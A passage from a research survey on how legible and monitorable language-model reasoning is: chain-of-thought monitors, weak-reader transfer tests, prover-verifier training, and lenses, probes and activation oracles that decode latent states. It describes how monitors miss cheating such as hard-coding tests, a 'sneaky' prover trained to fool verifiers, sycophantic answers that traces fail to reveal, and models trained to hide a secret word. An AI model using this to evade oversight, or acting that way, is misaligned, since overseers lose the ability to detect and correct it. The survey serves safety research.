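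The same distinction appears in a check by Roytburg and colleagues, who used Gemini 2.5 Flash to count how often a model switched from one line of reasoning to another in a trace. They compared Gemini with two people on 60 traces. Gemini and the people agreed fairly well on which traces had more switches (a rank correlation of 0.72) and on whether a trace had any (κ of 0.71), but poorly on the exact number (0.23). They disagreed partly because the question was ambiguous. If a model suggests four approaches in a row, it isn't obvious whether it has switched four times, once or never.

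*CLORE* (2026) has three commercial models estimate what percentage of a trace is illegible or irrelevant, then averages their estimates. Averaging helps if the models make different errors, but it can't remove errors that all three share.

An autorater is harder to check when most traces get high scores. Suppose two raters each give top marks to 95 of 100 traces and agree on 92 of them. Two raters assigning marks at random in those proportions would agree on about 90.5, so κ is only (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. The annotators in the human rights study had this problem, and anyone comparing people with Emmons and colleagues' autorater on ordinary traces would have it too. That comparison would need a sample with many traces that are moderately hard to follow.

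On the evidence so far, a sharp fall in the autorater's legibility score is a good reason to look at the traces, but a score of 99% is much weaker evidence that people could follow them.

### How a monitor can fall short

Many monitors aren't used as substitutes for human readers. A developer who wants to know whether a model cheated on a programming task cares only whether the monitor's answer is correct, and a monitor might answer correctly from a trace that no person could follow.

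Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, compare real monitors with an ideal one that knows exactly what the model will do after any given trace. They identify two sources of error. The information gap is how far the monitor's expectation of what the model will do, given the trace, differs from what the model actually tends to do. The elicitation error is how far the monitor's judgment of that output differs from the correct one. They prove that

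loss of accuracy ≤ √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

Both errors are average differences between probability distributions, measured in nats. If they add up to 0.02 nats, the monitor's accuracy is at most 20 percentage points below the ideal, and the actual gap may be much smaller.

Suppose a model has to write a program that passes two visible tests, and its trace ends "hc both, done". One monitor lacks the information that "hc" means hard-coding the expected answers, so it can't predict what the program will look like. This is an information gap, which a glossary would fix. Another monitor predicts the program perfectly but classifies hard-coding as acceptable. This is an elicitation error, which calls for clearer instructions or better judgment. Both monitors miss the cheating, so a poor monitoring result doesn't by itself show that a trace was hard to understand.

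Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate with current models. A model that monitors its own traces has, by definition, no information gap. This is the extreme case of the advantage a reader gets from knowing a code.

### Continuing another model's reasoning

The test in which Roytburg and colleagues have a weak model continue a strong model's trace doesn't ask the reader for an opinion at all. They call its main score transfer utility. For each x from 2% to 100% of the steps,

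μ(x) = average accuracy of the weak models after reading the first x% of the trace

transfer utility = average of μ(x) over all x

Here is a made-up example with only five values of x. The entries are the percentages of problems that the weak models solve:

| Writer of the traces | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 60 |
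| Model B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 30 |
| Model C | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three models look the same if the weak models see whole traces. A's steps help throughout, while B's reasoning helps little until the end, perhaps because B skips steps or because only the final line reveals the answer.

C gets a perfect score, but it could do that by stating the answer in its first sentence. Roytburg and colleagues therefore add a second measure, an entropy scaled from 0 to 1. It records how evenly the points at which weak models first succeed are spread along the trace. If a weak model that solves a problem from one prefix also solves it from every longer one, A scores 1, B about 0.40 and C 0. They also repeated the analysis without the prefixes in which the right answer had already appeared. The ranking of models stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.84.

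The experiment covered 84,396 traces from 12 open models on three sets of problems: competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA) and logic puzzles from the American law school entrance exam (LSAT). The main weak readers were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, with about one billion. They had up to 1,024 tokens to finish each problem. Roytburg and colleagues tested only problems that all the large models had solved, so the weak models always continued a trace that led to the right answer.

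More accurate models tended to write less useful traces, with a rank correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but came 11th of 12 for transfer utility. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking was third for accuracy and first for transfer utility, and R1 was near the top for both. Correlating the twelve models' published overall ranks gives only about −0.17, so the −0.39 evidently comes from a finer breakdown of the data. With so few models, adding a few more could change either figure a lot. The results show that a very accurate model can write traces that weak models struggle to use, but they provide little evidence that accuracy causes this.

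Trace length complicates the comparison because each prefix is a percentage of the full trace. Traces averaged 5,716 tokens for OpenReasoning-32B and 686 for Gemma-3-12B, so a 50% prefix from OpenReasoning-32B gives a weak model about eight times as much text. Longer traces had higher transfer utility, with a correlation of 0.68. Adjusting for length barely changed the relationship between transfer utility and accuracy, which went from −0.39 to −0.37.

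### Spotting errors

A trace that helps a weak model finish a problem may not help it judge whether the reasoning is correct. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by having weak monitors judge correct and incorrect traces. Some of the incorrect traces were the models' own failures. For each of the others, Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted one subtle error into a correct trace and carried it through to a wrong answer.

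Monitors can check work that they couldn't have done themselves. Phi, the most successful overall, solved only about 21% of the MATH problems unaided, but its balanced accuracy at judging traces with inserted errors was 0.87. The other columns show how closely its precision and F1 followed the transfer utility of the model that wrote the traces, before and after adjusting for length:

| Problems and errors | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Precision, adjusted | F1 | F1, adjusted |
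|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, inserted | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| MATH, natural | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| LSAT, inserted | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| LSAT, natural | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| GPQA, inserted | 0.57 | 0.77 | −0.09 | 0.06 | −0.17 |
| GPQA, natural | 0.54 | −0.31 | −0.15 | −0.71 | −0.44 |

On MATH, traces that were easier to continue were also easier to check. Phi's F1 on the models' natural errors was 0.80 for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B. On GPQA, this link disappears after controlling for length.

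Roytburg and colleagues attribute the difference to the knowledge each task requires. A monitor can redo a multiplication using only what is in the trace, but it can catch a wrong boiling point in a chemistry trace only if it knows the right one. Phi was barely better than guessing on GPQA, which also leaves little for transfer utility to predict.

### Agreement between weak readers

Phi and Llama ranked the twelve models' traces in nearly the same order for transfer utility, with a correlation of about 0.90. Rankings from a third weak model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, correlated with theirs at between 0.80 and 0.96. Stronger readers, tested on fewer problems, also ranked the traces similarly to Phi. Changing the set of problems affected the order somewhat more than changing the reader did.

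If legibility is a property of the trace, different readers should agree on the legibility ranking, and these readers did, even though the traces came from different writers. But every reader was a language model trained on mostly human text, which may be why they find the same things easy. Based on this result, we can say that one model's traces are more legible than another's to small language models, without specifying which small model. Roytburg and colleagues did not test human readers and leave that to future work.

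People may well rank the traces differently. R1 came third for transfer utility, but participants in the study by Bhambri and colleagues found its traces tiring and rated them lowest for predictability and faithfulness. That study didn't compare R1 with Kimi or GPT-OSS, so it doesn't show how people would rank these models.

Even the language models gave conflicting results when their task changed. On MATH traces with inserted errors, Phi's F1 rose with the writer's transfer utility (a correlation of 0.85), while Llama's fell (−0.61). For Llama, the MATH result holds only for precision, although Roytburg and colleagues describe it as holding for all three monitors. Llama's balanced accuracy on these traces was 0.40, worse than guessing, so its reversed order may reflect its failure at the task more than anything about the traces. Reward models, which developers train to score the quality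 of answers or steps, gave individual traces scores that had almost no correlation with transfer utility, the measure of how much traces help weak readers.

### From a small verifier to people

Earlier work by Kirchner and colleagues did include human readers. They first trained a GPT-4-family model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

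They then trained the model as a prover against a much smaller verifier. The prompt assigned the prover either a helpful role, in which it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, or a "sneaky" role, in which it was rewarded for incorrect solutions that did. In each round, they trained a new verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones using examples from earlier rounds, then trained the prover against it. Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions were correct more often.

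This training involved no people, but in the main test, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. The 75 participants made 15,983 judgments, again with 45 seconds each and without a calculator or scratch paper. By the end, the solutions were as easy to judge as those from before the training, and the prover was considerably more accurate. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a difference that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

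Legibility can therefore carry over from one kind of reader to another, at least for short mathematical solutions. The evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their accuracy.

The training went well when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. At a ten-thousandth, the prover learned to write repetitive nonsense, and when the two were equally large, the verifier didn't become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better training settings would have prevented these failures. Still, a solution that one model accepts won't necessarily be clear to people, and it seems to help if the verifier is weak enough that the steps must be spelled out but strong enough to follow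 them.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the legibility tax by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model, a translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions so they are easy to check. In the examples, legibility improved without any loss of accuracy, but the paper leaves measuring the gain with human readers to future work. A rewritten solution is also further from the reasoning that produced the answer, which matters to a reader who wants to know how the solver reached it.

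### Stronger monitors

Weak monitors are cheap, but developers can also use strong ones. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitorability as "a two-sided property" that depends on both the monitor and the model it reads. The study used 13 evaluations of three kinds:

| Kind of evaluation | What the monitor has to work out |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a change to the task, such as an added hint, changed the model's behaviour |
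| Process | Which of the possible routes to a solution the model took |
| Outcome property | Whether the output has a certain property, such as exploiting a flaw in the tests |

Putting the answer key in Carmen's prompt would be an intervention.

OpenAI tested many monitors on the same model, GPT-5 Thinking. Larger and more capable monitors generally did better, and monitors that reason before answering did better when they reasoned for longer. In a separate test on o4-mini, extra reasoning helped the monitor more when it could see the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers, plausibly because the chain of thought contains more evidence that a quick reading misses.

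To report that monitorability has improved, a developer therefore needs to use the same monitor, with the same reasoning effort, for both measurements. These comparisons don't show whether a stronger monitor would rank different models' traces differently.

How easily a monitor can read a model's reasoning also depends on the model being monitored. OpenAI found that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. In a series of models whose pretraining compute spanned a factor of 100, a smaller model reasoning at length could nearly match a larger one reasoning briefly, while being easier to monitor. A larger model can do more computation for each token it writes, so less of its reasoning may need to appear in the text. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one was a clear outlier, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

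Asking a model afterwards whether it had used a hint also helped, especially if the monitor could read the reasoning behind the reply as well as the reply itself.

Monitors did very badly on Scruples, a set of moral dilemmas that OpenAI used to test whether a model's reasoning shows that it is telling users what they want to hear. An experiment by Du and colleagues may help explain why. They gave a small Qwen model 100 Scruples dilemmas, with and without a cue suggesting an answer. Without the cue, 58% of its reasoning traces contained at least one step that clearly changed the likely answer. With the cue, only 15% did, and the model gave the suggested answer 95% of the time. If OpenAI's models behaved similarly, their traces contained little of what determined the answer, so a better monitor would have detected little more.

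### Finding the steps that mattered

Du and colleagues also tested whether models can identify the important steps from the text. They measure a step's importance by how much it changes the model's chance of reaching the same final answer. They call this the step's advantage and estimate it from 50 continuations at each point.

In one trace about a geometry problem, two sentences raise the possibility of a mistake, and they look equally important on the page. The first is about whether the model misread the problem, and the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer doesn't change. The second is about the coordinates of a particular point. The model then finds a wrong sign, and the chance jumps from about 52% to 94%.

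Four Qwen models acted as judges and rated each step's advantage between −1 and 1. Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it had changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Because only about 2% of steps qualified, the team scored the judges on how highly they ranked those steps. Even a perfect judge would not get a perfect score, because 50 continuations give only an estimate of a step's effect. To find a realistic maximum, the team used half of the continuations to predict the results from the other half.

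The best judge scored about a ninth of that maximum on the main test problems, and about a sixth on a set from another competition. Du and colleagues then fine-tuned the same four models on steps whose effects they had already measured. These trained critics did much better, but mainly on traces that ended in a wrong answer:

| Score on the main test problems | Wrong final answer | Right final answer |
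|---|---|---|
| Overall ranking (area under the precision–recall curve) | 0.28–0.30 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Realistic maximum | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Precision among the top 0.5% of steps | 0.55–0.60 | 0.08–0.16 |
| Realistic maximum | about 0.6 | 0.72 |

Some of the critics' success on wrong answers may have been easy to achieve, because those traces often go wrong at the end. The model writes an answer that its earlier steps don't support, and a critic can learn to pick out that final step. In traces that reached the right answer, the critics missed most of the steps that had made the difference.

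Larger critics were hardly better than small ones. The text therefore probably contains little usable information about which steps mattered, since size should have helped if the readers just weren't capable enough. This fits with Levy and colleagues' experiment, in which people did little better than guessing on a similar question.

A judge can understand the trace and still score low here, because advantage measures how much a step changed the model's chance of success, and a logically essential step may not change it. In Carmen's puzzles, 5 × 8 = 40 is needed for the total, but a competent model would almost certainly have worked it out anyway, so its advantage is close to zero. A judge who called the step important would be right that the argument needs it, but wrong about how much it changed the model's chance of success.

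## Reading continuous states with lenses and probes

A latent state has no built-in mapping to words, so researchers need a decoder to read it. The simplest decoders multiply the state by a matrix to score words or labels, then output the highest-scoring ones. Researchers call such a decoder a lens if it scores the model's whole vocabulary, and a probe if it scores labels they chose.

### The same computation with different numbers

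Suppose a tiny model stores an intermediate result as two numbers, (a, b). The state (1, 0) stands for "3" and (0, 1) stands for "5". To multiply the result by ten, the next layer computes 30a + 50b. A researcher's lens takes a as the score for "3" and b as the score for "5", and reports whichever has the higher score.

Now rotate every state by 90 degrees, which turns (a, b) into (−b, a), and make the next layer compute 30b − 50a instead.

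| Intermediate result | Old state | Old output | New state | New output | Lens reading of the new state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (1, 0) | 30 | (0, 1) | 30 | "5" |
| 5 | (0, 1) | 50 | (−1, 0) | 50 | "5" |

The model gives the same answers as before, but the lens now reads "5" in both cases. The second reading is correct only by luck, because a score of 0 beats a score of −1. The pair (0, 1) means 5 in the first model and 3 in the second because the next layer uses it differently.

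If R is the rotation and M is the next layer's matrix, the change is

h′ = R h

M′ = M Rᵀ

M′ h′ = M Rᵀ R h = M h

Rᵀ reverses the rotation R, so applying R and then Rᵀ changes nothing. Rotating the states is like renumbering a model's vocabulary, except that there is no new table for reading the rotated states.

In a full transformer, all the matrices that read from the state or write to it have to change together. *ARO* (2026) gives the rule of applying Rᵀ to those that read and R to those that write. The normalisation step between layers also has to work on rotated states. Many models use RMSNorm, which divides a state by its length. Rotation doesn't change the length, so RMSNorm still works as long as any rescaling of single coordinates is first moved into the neighbouring matrices, as *QuaRot* (2024) explains.

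The example would fail with LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, because LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates. This turns both (0, 1) and (−1, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5) before rescaling, so the next layer would receive the same input for 3 and 5. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to avoid this by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices too.

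*Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) uses rotation to hide prompts from the company that runs a model. The customer rotates the embeddings with a secret matrix, the company's server runs layers with matching weights, and the customer rotates the result back. Without the rotation, a server that compared the vectors with the public embedding table had the right token among its ten best guesses more than 35% of the time. With the rotation, the strongest attacks tested reached at most 1.3%, and the model's predictions were almost as good as before.

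The rotated vectors still contain the information, so a server that worked out the rotation could read them again. Yukhimchuk and colleagues had to fine-tune the models to make that difficult. Rotation also preserves each vector's length, so unless the customer has changed the embedding table too, the server can identify nearly every token from its vector's length alone.

### Why adapted models stay close to the vocabulary

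Coconut and CODI could in principle arrange their latent states in any way that their later steps can use. But both start from text models, and the same layers and output matrix W still have to produce the answer afterwards. Those layers have already learned to take word embeddings as input, so from the start of training they can more easily use a latent state that resembles one.

The link is closer in models with tied embeddings, where W is the same table as the input embeddings. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* that choosing the top-scoring token in these models means finding the embedding closest in direction to the hidden state. This is strictly true only if all the embeddings have the same length. Writing a token and reading it back replaces the state with that embedding. Feeding the state back directly does almost the same thing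 if the state was already close to an embedding. They report that latent reasoning worked much better in models with tied embeddings than in models without them.

The states are only partly tied to the vocabulary, because neither method trains latent states to resemble words, and CODI's small network can transform the state before it re-enters the model. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also warn that they may have succeeded in reading these models because the models were trained on written solutions. A model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining might be much harder to read with the same tools.

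### How the lenses and the probe work

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's own last step to a state from anywhere inside it:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

The logit lens needs no training. Each layer adds something to the state, so the final state is the intermediate state h plus whatever the remaining layers add. The lens in effect assumes that they add nothing, as *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) explains.

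That assumption works reasonably well for GPT-2 but badly for several later models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in more than half the layers of two open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top reading was often just the input token. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was so biased towards some words that its overall word frequencies differed from the model's real output by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the outputs of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differed by 0.0068 bits.

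The latent states in Coconut and CODI come from the final layer, so applying the logit lens to them skips no layers. But the unembedding matrix W normally receives states used to predict the next token, whereas these latent states are fed back into the model as its next input.

The tuned lens adds a correction before the logit lens:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A h + b)

Each layer has its own matrix A and vector b, which Belrose and colleagues trained to bring the reading at that layer as close as possible to the model's final output. The training needs no labels, only text to run through the model, and they used about 66 million tokens. The lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens did, and the A and b trained for one layer usually still worked on neighbouring layers. A lens trained on LLaMA also worked well on Vicuna, a chat model made from it.

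Because of this training, the tuned lens tends to show what the model is about to output. In the two-number example, it would learn to read "30" from the state that stands for 3. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* therefore uses the logit lens to measure how close a state already is to a readable answer.

A linear probe doesn't use W at all. Researchers choose a set of labels, such as the possible values of an intermediate result, and collect states whose correct labels they know. They then train a matrix U and a vector c to predict the labels:

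P(label k) = softmax(U h + c)ₖ

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) traces the tuned lens to probes of this kind, which Alain and Bengio used on image classifiers in 2016. A probe can find only the labels it was trained on, and only if a weighted sum of the coordinates can separate them. It may also pick up information that the model never uses, so, like any other trained decoder, it needs control tests.

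If the two-number model's W scores "3" and "5" in the same way as the original lens, the three instruments give three readings of one state:

| Instrument | What it needs | Reading of the rotated state for 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The model's own normalisation and W | "5" |
| Tuned lens | The same, plus a lot of text | "30" |
| Linear probe | Labelled states collected after the rotation | "3" |

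### Recovering solutions from Coconut and CODI

The readings of 30, 40 and 70 from Carmen's puzzles came from applying the logit lens to a Coconut version of GPT-2. Dilgren and Wiegreffe numbered its states from 0, and several of them had numbers from the solution among their three highest-scoring tokens:

| State | Numbers from the solution |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 10 |
| 1 | 30 |
| 2 | none |
| 3 | 5, 8 |
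| 4 | 40 |
| 5 | 30 |
| 6 | 70 |

The numbers needed for each multiplication appear just before its result. The top three tokens also include separators, an end-of-text marker and the word "whereas", so they are easier to interpret if the reader already knows the solution.

To test this on many problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a program that takes the ten highest-scoring tokens from each latent state and looks for a reference solution in them. It starts from the answer and works backwards, and every number has to appear before the result that depends on it. For problems that the models answered correctly, it recovered at least one reference solution this often:

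| Model | Numbers must come from the latent states | Numbers may also come from the question |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 65% | 93% |
| Coconut with Llama 3.2 1B, and both CODI models | 8–17% | 65–71% |

The paper's headline range of 65–93% comes from the right-hand column. For three of the four models, the lens mostly finds results such as 30, 40 and 70, and the program fills in the 10 × 3 from the question. A written trace would have included the whole multiplication, 10 × 3 = 30.

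With ten tokens per state, some matches could occur by chance, so the researchers also searched the tokens for solutions to unrelated problems with the same number of steps. The program found at least one of five such solutions only 2–8% of the time. It found the correct solution for 24–36% of the problems that the models got wrong, so a readable solution doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

Because a monitor wouldn't have a reference solution, Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried a second method, which guesses the calculation behind each reading and checks it by changing a number in the question. If the reading of 30 from state 1 really comes from 10 × 3, changing the 3 to a 4 should change the reading to 40. They made three such checks for each step, on 460 problems with suitable numbers. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, they could assemble a full solution for 93% of correct answers when they required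 one successful check per step, and for 67% when they required all three. Solutions were much harder to find for wrong answers. Coconut's rate was up to 49 percentage points lower with Llama 3.2 1B.

These checks show that the readings follow the numbers in the question but, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge, not that the model uses the states to get its answer. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) makes the same point about the logit lens in general and pairs it with experiments that alter the states.

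### Whether the models need what the lens finds

Cutting latent reasoning short changes these models' answers to arithmetic problems. But when Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained four models that could answer directly, after written reasoning or after latent steps, the latent steps made little difference. Compared with answering directly, they raised arithmetic accuracy by 5.9 percentage points in one model and 0.9 points in another, and lowered it slightly in the other two.

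Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, got a very different result by removing all the latent steps from finished GPT-2 models:

| Model | Arithmetic accuracy with latent steps | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Coconut with its training stages mixed | 30.8% | 39.1% |

The two studies are compatible if a model learns to depend on latent steps when late training always includes them, but can do without them if it has also practised answering directly. The third model fits this explanation, since it sometimes trained on other stages of Coconut's curriculum. Removing the steps therefore tests whether a particular model depends on them, not whether the problem requires them.

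Aswal and colleagues also built a control model with Coconut's curriculum but without the feedback. It received fixed tokens, learned during training, in place of latent states. Using the logit lens, they found correct intermediate results more often overall in this control than in CODI. The intermediate results may well be present in both models, since any position in a transformer can compute something from the question. But finding them doesn't show that the model reached them by passing states from step to step.

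Changing the states gives better evidence. Researchers changed the states in a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B, using 1,000 short problems that each have two intermediate results. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and then each member recruits 2 more people. The intermediate results are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24. The logit lens showed 8 at the third of six latent vectors and 16 at the fifth, while most readings elsewhere were hard to interpret.

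The researchers then replaced the third or fifth vector with an average taken from other problems. Accuracy fell if those problems had a different intermediate result, but didn't change if they had the same one. Replacing the other vectors had no effect. In another test, they blurred the numbers in the question until the model almost never answered correctly. Restoring the latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally, and vectors from different problems with the same intermediate results worked just as well. In this model, the numbers that the lens finds are evidently a large part of what the latent vectors contribute.

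These problems all had the same simple structure. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer CODI model on longer chains, where each step multiplies the running result by a new number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. If a chain starts at 3 and the new numbers are 4 and 7, the results are 13 and then 42.

In two-step chains, both the logit lens and a linear probe could read the intermediate result at all six latent positions. Its average probability was between 0.36 and 0.71 with the lens and close to 1 with the probe. To see which positions mattered, Liang and Pan let the answer depend on only one position at a time. Any one of the first four was enough to keep most of the accuracy, but neither the fifth nor the sixth was, although the result was readable there too.

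For chains of four or more steps, the lens and the probe could reliably read only the last one or two intermediate results, whereas a written solution would list them all. The arithmetic helps explain why a model could skip the earlier ones. Modulo 50, for example, multiplying by 25 and adding 1 gives 1 for every even number and 26 for every odd one, so only the parity of the previous result matters. When Liang and Pan replaced 50 with a prime number, which largely prevents this kind of loss, accuracy dropped and the intermediate results became hard to read or disappeared. Because the lens and the probe agree, the gaps probably reflect what the model computes rather than a limitation of either method.

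### Huginn under different lenses

Since Huginn's last state normally goes through the coda before it becomes a word, Lu and colleagues compared the logit lens with a coda lens, which sends every state through the coda's layers C first:

coda lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(C(norm(h))))

They gave Huginn sums such as (9 + 8) × 2 and applied both lenses after each of the four layers in the loop. These are examples of the five highest-scoring tokens:

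| State taken after | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First layer of the loop | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| Fourth layer of the loop | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

Each row shows one state, so the difference between its two lists comes entirely from the lens. Someone with only the logit lens might conclude that the fourth layer's state has nothing to do with arithmetic. The coda lens is the natural choice there because the coda learned to read that layer's output. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) notes that Ouro, another looped model, has no coda and needs only the normalisation and W.

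Lu and colleagues then looked for signs that Huginn works in stages, using the best layer for each lens. If it does, the 6 in 2 × 3 + 1 should become prominent before the 7. Over 67 problems that Huginn solved, the intermediate result and the final answer both rose quickly during the early passes, and the final answer was usually ahead. This is evidence against a simple sequence of steps, but Huginn solved only 19% of the problems overall, so it may be a poor model in which to look for one.

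Huginn's predictions do change over the course of the loop. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, read eight looped models after every pass, using each model's own output path. In six of them, 76% to 89% of tokens had reached their final value after one pass. In Huginn only 33% had, and it took 8 to 11 of the 16 passes for 90% of tokens to settle. They argue that such readings need no approximation, because every pass ends at the same place in the network. This argument is most convincing for models trained with varying numbers of passes, as Huginn was.

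A third kind of lens, the Jacobian lens, gave a misleading picture of how Huginn's states develop. Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures how a small change to a state affects a later state, averages this over many prompts to get a matrix J, and reads W J h. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this shows which words a state tends to promote later on, rather than only the likely next word.

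In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) fitted four such lenses to Huginn, aimed at the states after passes 4, 8, 12 and 16. They gave the model the prompt "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is" and looked for Tokyo. The first lens found it at passes 2 and 3, the second at pass 7, the third at passes 10 and 11, and the last at passes 14 and 15. Tokyo was present early on, but each lens found it only in the one or two passes before its target.

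With only these four lenses, concepts seemed to accumulate from pass to pass. The trend disappeared when Wang and Reid fitted a lens for every pass, so it had come from the uneven distances between the states and the lenses' targets. Results from Ouro were similarly misleading when a lens was aimed at the model's final output. That lens showed only punctuation during the first three loops, while lenses aimed at the end of each loop showed the unspoken word "Italy" from the second loop onwards in a riddle about a boot-shaped country.

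Huginn normally receives the embedded question on every pass through its loop. In another experiment, Wang and Reid cut the question off halfway through. Until then, the answer's typical rank among the vocabulary had been 11. One pass later it was 2,749, and soon it was no better than chance. So although Tokyo is readable throughout, Huginn seems to keep recomputing it from the question rather than building on the previous pass the way each line of written arithmetic builds on the one before.

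### When a lens finds nothing

An empty or garbled reading can mean that the state lacks the information or that the lens is wrong for it. One way to tell is to read the same states with lenses that were trained differently. In an experiment on the Llama version of CODI, the output of tuned lenses depended heavily on which latent states they were trained on. A lens trained on the first, third and fifth latent states produced only numbers, even at a position before latent reasoning had begun. One trained on the second, fourth and sixth produced many more words and line breaks, and one trained on the fifth alone often produced "Therefore".

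The lenses trained on latent states also failed on ordinary states, and a lens trained on ordinary text read the latent states better than they did. The latent lenses were trained on only about 500 problems, so they may have learned patterns specific to a few positions rather than a general translation. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about CODI's states, while the success of the text-trained lens is further evidence that those states stay close to the ones the model uses for words.

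The logit lens and the tuned lens can also both fail to interpret states that another method can. *LatentLens* (2026) studied states that come from images rather than words, in four combinations of language model and image encoder. The tuned lens made slightly more of them interpretable than the logit lens in one combination and fewer in the other three. The paper's own method did far better than both in all four.

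A change of coordinates may improve a poor reading, as in the two-number example. Chang and colleagues compared latent states with a model's states at the end of each written reasoning step. The two sets were clearly separate, but a single trained linear map brought the latent states much closer to their written counterparts. The two kinds of state therefore share a good deal of structure that a fixed lens could miss.

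*The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports a case where the latent states do seem to be empty. Its Jacobian lens recovered real content from a model's written reasoning about chess but found nothing comparable in the latent states, which looked much the same whatever was on the board. The paper takes this as evidence about the states rather than the lens, because the lens had already worked on text. However, a lens can work on text states and still fail on latent states that are arranged differently. The stronger evidence is that replacing the latent states had almost no effect on whether the model made legal moves, so even a better lens would have found little in them that the model used for that purpose.

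## Trained decoders that describe states in words

A lens or a probe can only pick from a fixed list of words or labels. To get whole sentences, researchers train a language model to take a state as part of its input and write about it. They have mostly used states from ordinary text models, which are called activations. Like Coconut's latent states, activations are unreadable to people, but an ordinary model doesn't feed them back to itself in place of words.

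A trained decoder can express far more than a lens. But it can also write a fluent sentence about any vector, even a random one, so a description can be readable even if its content didn't come from the state.

### Questions with known answers

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle from a copy of the model under study, called the target. The target first processes a text, and the researchers record its vectors at one layer. They then give the oracle a prompt such as:

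Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

Each of the three question marks holds a place for one recorded vector. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the recorded vector v to the oracle's own state h at that place:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The bars stand for a vector's length. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the rule shrinks v to a twentieth of its size before adding it. This keeps only the direction of v, so vectors from different layers are all added at a size the oracle can handle. The remaining layers then process the prompt as usual, and the oracle writes its answer.

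The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Example | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | "What is the assistant's tone?" | The instructions that the target had received |
| Classification | "Is this statement true?" | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| Neighbouring text | Write the few tokens before or after the recorded ones | The text itself |

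In all of these, the researchers could check the answer without understanding the activations. The tests were harder. In one, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from such a model, and the word appeared nowhere in the text. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals, which was based on the logit lens.

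### Rebuilding a state from its description

Known answers limit training to things that researchers can already find out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this by training two models together. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces a vector R(z). The better R(z) matches h, the better the description counts as being. Together the two models form a natural language autoencoder. In symbols,

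loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

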